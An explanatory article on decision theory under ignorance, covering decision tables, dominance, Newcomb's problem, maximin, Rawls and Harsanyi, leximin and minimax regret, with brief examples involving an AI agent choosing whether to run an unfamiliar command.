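# Decision rules for unknown probabilities, and what they say about AI safety choices

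## What is a decision under ignorance?

A decision under ignorance is a choice in which the agent knows what each option would lead to in each possible state of the world, but not how likely those states are. The agent may be a person, a government or a piece of software. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, defines such a decision as one in which the agent lacks subjective probabilities (degrees of confidence expressed as numbers) for some of the possible outcomes, and so cannot calculate the expected value of its options.

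Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and its information, is easiest to apply when the probabilities are known. From the 1940s, statisticians and economists proposed rules that don't require them. According to Sinn (1980), the classical ones include Abraham Wald's rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, Leonid Hurwicz's index of optimism and pessimism, and the minimax regret principle of Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage. A much older idea, from Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum, took a different approach and studied such rules through the general conditions, or axioms, that a rule might have to meet. The "Nature" of the title is a fictitious opponent whose aims are completely unknown to the chooser.

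The rules often conflict, and each has well-known critics. They have also become practically important in artificial intelligence, both for people who must decide whether to build systems whose dangers have no agreed probabilities and for engineers whose software must act in environments that are new to it.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A driver in a foreign country has to reach a town on the far side of a mountain range. The short road goes over a pass, and the long one follows the valley. The pass may be shut, and she will not find out until she is nearly at the top.

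| | Pass open | Pass shut |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pass | arrives early | arrives very late |
| Take the valley road | arrives on time | arrives on time |

The rows are the acts she can choose, and the columns are possible states of the world, which she does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. Ellsberg assumes this scheme throughout *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), as does nearly everyone else who writes on the subject.

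The states in the table's columns must meet two requirements. First, exactly one of them must be true, so they cannot overlap and must cover every possibility. Second, the choice of act must not make any state more or less likely. If the driver's heavy lorry could bring down the snow that shuts the pass, her choice affects whether the pass is shut, and the table misdescribes her problem.

Beyond that, she has some freedom in how she draws the table. She could divide "pass shut" into "shut by snow" and "shut by rockfall", with the same outcomes in both columns. Under some rules, this division changes which option she should choose, and Gustafsson's paper is about this problem.

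### How much the agent knows

People can face the same table with very different amounts of knowledge. If the driver has just heard on the radio that the pass is open, she faces a decision under certainty. Only one column is left, and she picks the better cell in it.

Suppose instead that the road authority publishes records showing that the pass has been shut on one in ten days like this one. She now has a probability for each state, so her choice is a decision under risk. Roulette and life insurance are the usual examples.

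Perhaps she has no records, only the word of a garage owner that the pass shuts "now and then, but nothing like every other day". She takes this to mean a chance somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, because her evidence limits the probability without fixing it. She would also face ambiguity if she knew only that the pass is more likely to be open than shut, since that puts the chance of closure below 50 per cent. Ellsberg, who took the word from the psychological literature, used it for cases where information is scanty, vague or contradictory.

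A person faces a decision under ignorance when she knows the possible states of the world but has no evidence about how likely each one is. She can still draw a decision table with a column for each state, but she has no grounds for assigning any of them a probability, or even a range of probabilities narrower than zero to one.

Unawareness is a further condition. There may be a checkpoint halfway up the road that turns back foreign cars, but she has never thought of this, so her table has no column for it. A rule that works on the table's columns can't help her with a missing one, so unawareness needs separate treatment.

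These conditions differ by degree. As the range from 5 to 40 per cent narrows towards a single figure, the driver approaches risk, and as it widens, she approaches ignorance. Complete ignorance is rarer than casual talk suggests. In Milnor's treatment, as Ellsberg reports it, a completely ignorant agent meets two requirements: her ranking of acts stays the same when two states swap their columns of payoffs, and when someone adds a duplicate of an existing column. If the driver would rather bet on the pass being open than bet on it being shut for the same prize, because mountain roads are usually open, she fails the first requirement and was not completely ignorant. Ellsberg stresses that the two requirements suit only special circumstances, and would be unreasonable for anyone who definitely believed one state more likely than another.

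The best-known distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for measurable chances and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones. Economists have largely followed him, so "uncertainty" in their papers often means what philosophers call ignorance. Gustafsson thinks the economists' usage is unfortunate, since "uncertainty" suggests only the absence of certainty and would seem to include risk as well. In the literature on regulation, "ignorance" instead means unawareness.

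It is disputed whether an agent ever lacks probabilities, because Savage argued in 1954 that anyone whose preferences are orderly enough acts as if she had them.

### Utility and expected utility

So far the cells hold descriptions, but most rules require numbers. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the agent's own standards, not how much money it brings. Daniel Bernoulli distinguished utility from money in the eighteenth century to explain why hardly anyone would pay much to play a gamble with infinite expected winnings.

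For some purposes, a utility only needs to record a ranking. If the driver prefers early arrival to punctual arrival, and punctual arrival to late arrival, any three descending numbers will do. To capture more than a ranking, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944 to measure utility using lotteries. For example, early arrival can have the value 10 and very late arrival the value 0. The driver then chooses between arriving on time for certain and a lottery that gives early arrival with a stated probability and very late arrival otherwise. The probability of early arrival is adjusted until she has no preference between the two options. If that happens at 0.8, punctual arrival has a utility of 8.

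The values 10 and 0 are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, loses no information. The method does fix the ratios between the gaps in utility. For this driver, the gap between very late and on time is four times the gap between on time and early.

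The wheel in this procedure has known odds, unlike the mountain pass, so an agent can have utilities for its outcomes without having probabilities for its states. Isaac Levi, who wrote the introduction to Ellsberg's book, borrows the terms "roulette lottery" for a lottery whose probabilities are given and "horse lottery" for one whose probabilities are not, such as a bet at the races.

When there are probabilities, the standard advice is to maximise expected utility. For each act, multiply the utility in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results:

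EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If the pass is shut one day in ten, taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The valley road gives 8 whatever happens, so the driver should take the pass. The two routes have equal expected utility when the chance of a closed pass is 20 per cent. Under ambiguity, she might know only that the chance is between 5 and 40 per cent. That range includes 20 per cent, so the better choice depends on which end of the range she believes. Under ignorance, she has no probabilities to use, so she cannot calculate the expected utility of taking the pass.

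### Which rules need more than a ranking

The rules for ignorance differ in how much information about utilities they require. Dominance rules out an act if another does better in every state. It compares two outcomes in the same state at a time, so it requires only a ranking within each state. Maximin, Wald's rule, selects the act whose worst outcome is best. It compares outcomes from different states, but it also requires only a ranking.

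The remaining rules depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Minimax regret calculates how far each act falls short of the best outcome available in each state, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. The Hurwicz rule picks the act with the highest weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with a weight α on the best. The Laplace rule gives every state the same probability and maximises expected utility.

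A second driver illustrates the difference. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the first, but early arrival matters far more to her, so punctual arrival is worth only 3 on the same scale. The table gives the number each rule uses, with α set to one half.

| | Take the pass | Valley road, first driver | Valley road, second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome (maximin) | 0 | 8 | 3 |
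| Average over states (Laplace) | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Average of best and worst (Hurwicz) | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Largest shortfall (minimax regret) | 8 for the first driver, 3 for the second | 2 | 7 |

Under maximin, both drivers take the valley route. Under the other three rules, the first driver takes the valley route and the second takes the pass, although they rank the outcomes in the same order. (The Laplace and Hurwicz figures match only because there are two states.) An agent that can only rank its outcomes cannot use those three rules.

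These rules do not, however, need a true zero. If all the payoffs are multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added, the ranking of acts stays the same. *Decision-making under ignorance* (Cordone, 2024), a set of lecture slides for a master's course at the University of Milan, lists this among the properties that the standard rules share. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility is therefore sufficient for all of these rules.

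### A table with four acts

The mountain road example is too simple to show much about how the rules differ. A table of utilities with four acts and four states shows the differences better.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Act a₂ yields the same modest amount in every state. Act a₃ yields a large amount in s₂ and nothing in any other state. Acts a₁ and a₄ fall between these extremes. Act a₁ does fairly well in two states, and a₄ does best in s₂ but also yields something elsewhere.

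Cordone teaches from almost the same table, but with costs instead of benefits. Subtracting each cost from 4 gives the table above, except that the payoff of a₃ in s₄ is −2 instead of 0.

If the agent had probabilities, expected utility would settle the matter, and it would settle it differently for different probabilities:

| Probabilities of s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
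| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | a₁ |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | a₂ |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | a₃ |

No row of this kind could have a₄ alone in the last column. For a₄ to do at least as well as a₃, we need p₁ + 3p₂ ≥ 4p₂, so s₁ must be at least as likely as s₂. For a₄ to do at least as well as a₁, we need p₁ + 3p₂ ≥ 2p₁ + 2p₂ + p₄, so s₂ must be at least as likely as s₁ and s₄ together. Both conditions hold only if s₁ and s₂ are equally likely and s₄ has zero probability, and then a₁, a₃ and a₄ have equal expected utility. So an agent that maximises expected utility will never have a reason to prefer a₄ to all the other acts, whatever it believes about the states.

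Take the probabilities away and the agent needs some other rule. The rules on offer disagree about this table.

### An unfamiliar command

The same structure occurs in the ordinary work of AI agents, which here means language models that can run commands on a computer. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. Among the company's own tools, the agent finds a command called "tidy". It has no manual, and there is no record of anyone running it.

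The agent can run the command, delete old files one by one, which is slow, or stop and ask an engineer. It can also list some things the command might do: clear out temporary files, as the job requires, delete the backups along with them, or do nothing. For each of these, the agent can say how each of its three options would turn out, so it can fill in the whole table. But it has no record of how often commands like this one destroy something.

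One could object that the agent is not completely ignorant, because the command's name is a hint to a model trained on a lot of code, which has seen many commands with similar names. If that counts as evidence about this particular tool, the case is one of ambiguity. The list of states may also be too short, since the command could do something the agent has not thought of, such as locking out every other user. Asking the engineer is still one of the acts in the table, and its outcome is poor if the disk fills up before anyone replies.

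## When does dominance settle the choice?

An agent can sometimes discard an act without knowing anything about how likely the states are. Here is the four-act table again, with a fifth act at the bottom.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a₅ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Act a₃ yields 2 more than a₅ in s₂ and the same in every other state. Act a₄ yields more than a₅ in s₁ and s₂, and a₁ yields more in s₁ and s₄; both match a₅ in the remaining states. An agent who can choose any of these three acts has no reason to choose a₅. Act a₂ does not dominate a₅, because it yields less in s₂.

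One act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It strictly dominates the other if it is better in every state. Acts a₁, a₃ and a₄ all weakly dominate a₅, but none strictly dominates it, because all four acts yield 0 in s₃. A fee worth one unit of utility for taking a₅ would lower its payoffs to (−1, 1, −1, −1), and a₁, a₃ and a₄ would then strictly dominate it.

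The strict dominance principle requires an agent to prefer one act to another if the first strictly dominates the second. The weak dominance principle also requires this preference when the first only weakly dominates the second.

Milnor, and later the economist Ken Binmore, called the strict dominance principle "Strong Domination". "Strong" describes the relation between the acts, which is harder to satisfy when one act must be better in every state. Gustafsson calls the same principle the "Weak Principle of Statewise Dominance", where "weak" describes the principle itself, which constrains the agent less because it covers fewer pairs of acts.

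Gustafsson defends both principles by arguing that an agent should prefer a dominating act because it has at least one advantage over the act it dominates and no disadvantage. But several well-known rules violate the weak principle. Maximin, for example, ranks a₃ and a₅ equally because they have the same worst outcome.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage built his 1954 theory on similar case-by-case reasoning. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. So he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and thought that hardly any other principle of decision was as readily accepted.

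Savage left the sure-thing principle informal and used it to motivate two of his formal axioms, P2 and P3. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) prove in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that each of these axioms is equivalent to a dominance condition if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive (the agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons never run in a circle).

P3 requires the agent to rank two outcomes in the same order whichever event they occur in, except for events that make no difference to its preferences. This is equivalent to the kind of dominance in the table above, where the state determines the outcome of every act.

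If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, P2 requires the agent's ranking of them not to depend on what those outcomes are. The equivalent dominance condition lets the agent compare two acts one event at a time, even if each event leaves much uncertain about the outcomes. The businessman reasons this way if he knows that the Democrat will win but not what the property will then be worth.

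P2 is the more controversial of the two. Most alternatives to expected utility theory weaken it, whereas few people object to dominance between the outcomes in each state. An agent can therefore reject Savage's theory and still discard a₅. Baccelli and Hartmann add that even P3 can be disputed, because a thing's value may depend on the state, as when an umbrella is worth more in the rain. When the cells of a table contain utilities, as they do here, those utilities already include any such difference.

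### Do risk-averse agents break the principle?

Schwarz remarks in his blog post *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* that the weak dominance principle is contested. He reads the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as arguing that risk-averse agents need not obey it.

Buchak's theory does allow more caution than expected utility theory. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a paper drawn from the book, she describes a man who gets as much pleasure from a second $50 as from the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100. He cares about the worst that a gamble could bring as well as its average. For a gamble with two outcomes, her theory starts with the utility of the worse one and adds part of the possible gain:

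value = u(worse) + R(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and R is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have R(p) = p², so a coin toss between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth 25 to her instead of 50.

Improving the gamble in only one state still raises its value to the cautious agent. The value rises to 27.5 if the better outcome increases from 100 to 110, and to 32.5 if the worse outcome increases from 0 to 10 instead. The two values differ because the agent gives the two improvements different weights.

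The theory itself requires this. As Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Buchak insists that R be strictly increasing because she thinks that improving any possible outcome must make a gamble better. She notes that relaxing this condition would allow maximin, but it would mean giving up the account of means and ends on which her theory rests. Schwarz's remark therefore applies to the relaxed version, not to the theory Buchak defends. Like agents who maximise expected utility, her agents can be indifferent to an improvement in a state that has zero probability.

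### When no act dominates

The principle's main limitation is that it seldom applies. In the original table, none of the four acts dominates any other. For instance, a₁ beats a₂ in two states but loses to it in s₃, and a₃ loses to a₄ in s₁ but beats it in s₂. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of states grows. If the payoffs of two acts are independent random numbers, the chance that one act beats the other in every state is one in eight with four states, and one in 512 with ten. Real payoffs aren't random numbers, but an option that people consider usually has some advantage over the alternatives.

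An agent can extend the dominance principle slightly by tossing a coin. Suppose she takes a₁ on heads and a₃ on tails. A fair coin has known odds, so she can work out the plan's expected utility in each state, which is (1, 3, 0, 0.5). The plan weakly dominates a₄, which pays (1, 3, 0, 0). This explains why a₄ was never the single best act under any probabilities, although no other act in the table dominates it. The agent still can't use dominance to choose among a₁, a₂ and a₃.

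### States that depend on the act

The dominance argument leads to absurd conclusions when used carelessly. Suppose the owner of a chemical works is deciding whether to pay for safety precautions. The precautions would lower the owner's utility by 1 unit, and a disaster would lower it by 100.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Skip precautions | −100 | 0 |
| Take precautions | −101 | −1 |

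Dominance settles a choice only if the choice doesn't affect how likely each state is. Precautions break this requirement because they make a disaster less likely. Skipping them is better by 1 in both columns, so it strictly dominates taking them, but that doesn't justify skipping them. The same reasoning would imply that nobody should ever wear a seat belt. The businessman's reasoning would also fail if buying the property could swing the election.

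The owner can repair the table by choosing states that his decision leaves alone. For example, he can ask what the works is like before he does anything to it:

| | Dangerous if unguarded | Safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Skip precautions | −100 | 0 |
| Take precautions | −1 | −1 |

Neither act now dominates the other. If the owner had probabilities, he should take precautions whenever the chance that the works is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. Without probabilities, he needs one of the other rules.

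This second table assumes that the precautions always work and never cause harm. Dropping that assumption gives four states, one for each way in which a disaster could depend on the precautions:

| | Disaster only if unguarded | No disaster either way | Disaster either way | Disaster only if guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip precautions | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Take precautions | −1 | −1 | −101 | −101 |

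Schwarz uses the philosopher David Lewis's term "dependency hypotheses" for states of this kind. Skipping precautions is better in three of the four columns, but it dominates only if the owner can rule out the first. Someone considering safety precautions usually can't rule it out.

### Newcomb's problem

In the chemical works, the owner's choice helps cause the disaster and is also evidence about whether one will occur. Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, separates these two kinds of dependence.

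You have two boxes in front of you, one transparent and one opaque, and you may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives the usual amounts, with $1,000 in the transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in the opaque one. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

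| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it strictly dominates. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty and receive $11,000 on average, while those who take only the opaque box average $990,000. This calculation treats the choice as evidence about the contents, and under it taking only the opaque box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

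Whether dominance applies here depends on what it means for a state to be independent of an act. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* sets out a causal test that Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other. The contents of the box pass this test because the being has already filled it or left it empty. They fail an evidential test, which requires that learning what you chose not change the probability of the state.

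Redrawing the table doesn't settle the dispute as it did for the chemical works, because each side can draw a table whose states are independent of the acts in its own sense. Take the states to be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". One box then pays $1,000,000 or $0, and both boxes pay $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice dominates. If the predictor is equally reliable whichever choice you make, these states pass the evidential test but fail the causal one. If the million is already in the box, taking one box would make the prediction right and taking both would make it wrong.

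People who take one box point out that they end up rich. *Timeless Decision Theory* reports the standard reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, which is no argument for being irrational. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Newcomb's problem*.

The two tests agree for most decisions. Choosing the mountain pass doesn't close it, and the driver learns nothing about the snow from her own choice. A dominance argument is safest when the states pass both tests, because it then doesn't depend on who is right about the boxes.

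### Which states count as possible?

A dominance argument also depends on which states the table includes. If s₃ is deleted from the table at the start of this section, a₁ yields (2, 2, 1) and a₂ yields (1, 1, 1), so a₁ weakly dominates a₂, although neither dominated the other before. The agent may therefore reject a₂ on dominance alone only if s₃ is not a real possibility. Gustafsson's principles refer to "epistemically possible" states, those that the agent's knowledge does not rule out, but people often disagree about what their knowledge rules out.

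Weak dominance is also fragile, because it may depend on a single column. Act a₃ is better than a₅ only in s₂. If the agent learns that s₂ is impossible, the two acts are equally good. If she thinks s₂ is extremely far-fetched, the principle still requires her to prefer a₃, which seems right when a₃ has no extra downside. Strict dominance is more robust because it survives the deletion of columns as long as one is left, but adding a column can destroy either kind of dominance.

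With infinitely many states, a state can be possible and still have zero probability. A dart must land somewhere on the board, but an idealised dart has zero chance of hitting any particular point. Someone who maximises expected utility would be indifferent to a prize for hitting exactly that point, which violates the weak dominance principle. *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* avoids this difficulty by defining "almost strict" dominance, which requires the better act to be at least as good in every state and strictly better except on a set of states with zero probability. An agent under ignorance can't use this definition, because it has no probabilities to tell it which states it may neglect.

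### Savage's axioms and dominated acts

Shuo Li (2026) argues in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a LessWrong post, that an agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms can be indifferent between two acts even when one is better in every state. This would be more worrying than ignoring a prize that has zero probability, which few people would mind. Li produced the proofs jointly with Jingni Yang.

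The argument depends on how probabilities add up. Everyone agrees that if no two of a finite number of possibilities can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Standard probability theory extends this rule to infinite sequences of possibilities, which is called countable additivity, but Savage's axioms guarantee only the finite rule. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), he knew of no argument that required more, and he thought it natural to want a probability that treats all the whole numbers alike. Countable additivity forbids this, because the probabilities would add up to infinity if each number had the same positive probability, and to zero rather than one if each had probability zero. Under the finite rule, each number can have probability zero while the whole collection has probability one.

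Suppose the states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with zero probability. Act f yields 0 in every state, and act g yields 1/n in state n. Act g is better in every state, so it strictly dominates f.

The first 99 states together have zero probability, so they add nothing to the expected utility of g. In every remaining state g gains at most 1/100, so its expected utility is at most 1/100. Leaving out the first 999 states lowers this limit to 1/1,000, and leaving out more states makes it as small as we like. The expected utility of g must therefore be 0, the same as that of f, and the agent is indifferent between them.

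Li claims that this is unavoidable for anyone who satisfies all of Savage's axioms when the outcomes form a continuous range, such as the real numbers from 0 to 1. The axioms require infinitely many states and assign a probability to every set of states. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, the result needs no further assumption. For larger infinite sets of states, such as the points on a line, Li also assumes the axiom of constructibility, a principle of set theory that restricts which infinite sets exist and that mathematicians do not usually assume. In those cases, the improvement is guaranteed on an event with positive probability, but not necessarily in every state.

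Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, had already given an example of an agent who satisfies the axioms and is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, traced this willingness to the failure of countable additivity. Both papers appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Li adds the claim that every probability satisfying Savage's axioms has this defect, but the claim rests on weaker authority. The full proof is a file on a shared drive, and a funding proposal for the work, Manifund's *Three Impossibility Theorems for Behavioral AI Alignment*, lists a preprint as a future milestone and describes objections from referees as expected.

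One commenter on the post objected that the construction depends on probabilities that are only finitely additive, an approach most mathematicians have abandoned. Li agreed that the problem disappears if one requires countable additivity and gives probabilities only to some sets of states, but replied that this sacrifices the generality Savage wanted. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the same construction and notes that one could also avoid the problem by adding dominance as an axiom.

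Li challenges a common argument that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility because they would otherwise choose dominated acts. If the theorem is right, an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still choose a dominated act. Li calls these implications speculative and concedes that only finitely many states may be relevant to a real system.

None of this affects the finite tables people normally use to set out their decisions. Wakker showed that strict dominance still holds for acts with finitely many outcomes. If g beats f in every column of a finite table, the expected utility of g exceeds that of f by at least the smallest margin, whatever the probabilities. In the infinite example, the margins are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so there is no smallest margin.

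## What do maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule recommend?

Dominance removes a₅ from the table, but it doesn't determine which of the other four acts to choose. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule do, and their recommendations differ.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Hurwicz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2α |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
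| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4α |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3α |

Maximin picks a₂, which has the best worst outcome. Minimax regret picks a₄, which has the smallest maximum regret. The Hurwicz rule picks a₃ if α, the weight on the best outcome, is above 1/4, and a₂ if it is below.

### Maximin

Write u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. Under maximin, the agent chooses the act with the largest value of

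min over s of u(a, s)

Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) calls this value the act's security level. Statisticians often count losses instead of utilities and so minimise the maximum loss, which is why the rule is also called "minimax".

The rule comes from statistics, and Wald (1950) gave it a general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions*. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of his 1954 book, explains why Wald needed such a rule. Wald thought that statistics should guide action, but he belonged to a school that considered it meaningless to give a probability to a fixed but unknown fact, so he needed a way to act without one. According to Savage, Wald never argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

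The best argument for maximin is that it gives the agent the highest guaranteed payoff, and she needs no beliefs about the states to find it. Here a₂ guarantees 1 unit, and no other act guarantees more than 0. The guarantee matters most when someone is working against her. If a rival could see her choice and then pick the state, a₃ would give her 0, never the 4 in s₂.

In a game between two players with directly opposed interests, each player has reason to expect the other to play for the best guarantee, and this gives each a reason to do the same. Luce and Raiffa point out that this reason is missing when the opponent is Nature, which has no aims. They still allow that a rule as conservative as playing for the best guarantee may make sense in some settings.

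Schwarz shows how maximin can be too cautious. Two people walking in a park find a discarded plastic bag, and one offers the other a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." on it in green ink, in which case the second person pays a penny. Neither of them knows anything special about the bag, so she has no reason to suspect a trick. But the worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny, and the worst outcome of refusing is no change, so an agent who follows maximin refuses.

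One could reply that this case is an unfair test of a rule for ignorance, because everybody knows that bags in parks hardly ever contain inscribed tetrahedra. Schwarz would accept part of this reply, since he doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities. But Luce and Raiffa report a version of the objection that doesn't rely on such knowledge. One act yields 0 in the first state and 100 in the second, and the other yields 1 in both. Maximin favours the second act, and would still favour it if the 1 fell to 0.00001 and the 100 rose to a million. Even for someone with no idea which state is true, a possible million is a lot to give up for such a small guarantee.

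### Rawls and Harsanyi

The most famous use of maximin is in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or tastes. Each position in society then counts as a possible state of the world, because any of them might turn out to be one's own. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst position, and so would accept inequalities only if these improved the prospects of the worst off.

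Rawls thought maximin was reasonable when the chooser has good grounds to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives intolerable. He believed the choice behind the veil of ignorance had all these features, but he did not recommend maximin for everyday decisions.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. He thought people who don't know who they will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. His 1975 reply to Rawls describes someone choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. A person following maximin would stay in New York, however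 small the chance of a crash.

The example counts against maximin as a general rule, but it doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using the rule, because airlines have good accident statistics and this person cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi's more damaging point is that maximin is sensible only where it recommends nearly the same choice as maximising expected utility. If someone cares little about gains above the minimum, or finds the worst outcome intolerable, her utilities already reflect that. Maximising expected utility will then also lead her to avoid the worst outcome unless it is very unlikely. So the dispute is about whether people behind the veil have any basis for probabilities. Rawls thought they had none, and Harsanyi thought that equal chances were the natural assumption.

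### Ties and leximin

Maximin compares acts only by their worst outcomes, so it ties a₅ with a₃ even though a₃ weakly dominates a₅. Luce and Raiffa suggest discarding dominated acts, which removes a₅ whenever a₃ is available.

A more systematic repair is leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin". The agent compares the worst outcomes of two acts, as before. If these are equal she compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until she finds a difference. Sorted from worst to best, the payoffs are:

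| | Worst | Second | Third | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rows follow leximin's ranking. Act a₂ still comes first, and a₃ beats a₅ at the last comparison. With finitely many states, leximin ranks a dominating act above the act it dominates. If one act is at least as good as another in every state and better in one, each number in its sorted list is at least as high as the corresponding number in the other list, and at least one is higher. The economist Eric Maskin gave axioms for leximin in *Decision making under ignorance with implications for social choice* (1979).

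Leximin only breaks maximin's ties, so it is just as cautious when the worst outcomes differ. An agent who follows leximin also turns down the million pounds.

### Tossing a coin

An agent can sometimes improve her guarantee by choosing at random. Suppose act b₁ yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and act b₂ yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Each act guarantees only 0. If she tosses a fair coin and takes b₁ on heads and b₂ on tails, her expected utility is 1/2 in both states, so the toss has a security level of 1/2.

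Randomizing doesn't help in the four-act table. Only a₂ yields any utility in s₃, so any plan that gives another act a positive probability has an expected utility below 1 in that state.

Statisticians have a practical interest in this because maximin can recommend random sampling. In a slightly simplified version of one of Savage's examples, there are three numbered coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. Someone has to guess the denomination of the odd coin. A wrong guess costs 8, and she may look at one coin first for a fee of 1. If she doesn't look and guesses each denomination with probability 1/2, her expected cost is 4 in every state. Looking at a coin fixed in advance doesn't help, because that coin may be the odd one, and the lowest expected cost she can then guarantee is 5. But if she looks at a coin picked at random and guesses the opposite denomination,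 she is wrong only when she has picked the odd coin, which happens one time in three. Her expected cost is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, in every state, so maximin recommends sampling a coin at random.

It is less clear that the coin toss between b₁ and b₂ benefits the agent. After the toss she still takes b₁ or b₂, and either could leave her with 0. Tossing a coin helps against an opponent because he can't predict what she will do, but nature makes no predictions. Savage adds that an agent who assigns probabilities never has a reason to prefer a mixture to all of its parts. The mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the best of them.

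### Minimax regret

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement on maximin. The regret of an act in a state is the gap between its utility and the best utility available in that state:

r(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

The agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. In the four-act table, the best available utilities in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting each act's payoffs from these gives its regrets:

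| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a₂ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a₃ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Act a₄ is not the best in any state, but it is never more than 1 unit short of the best. Maximin's choice, a₂, falls furthest short, by 3 units in s₂.

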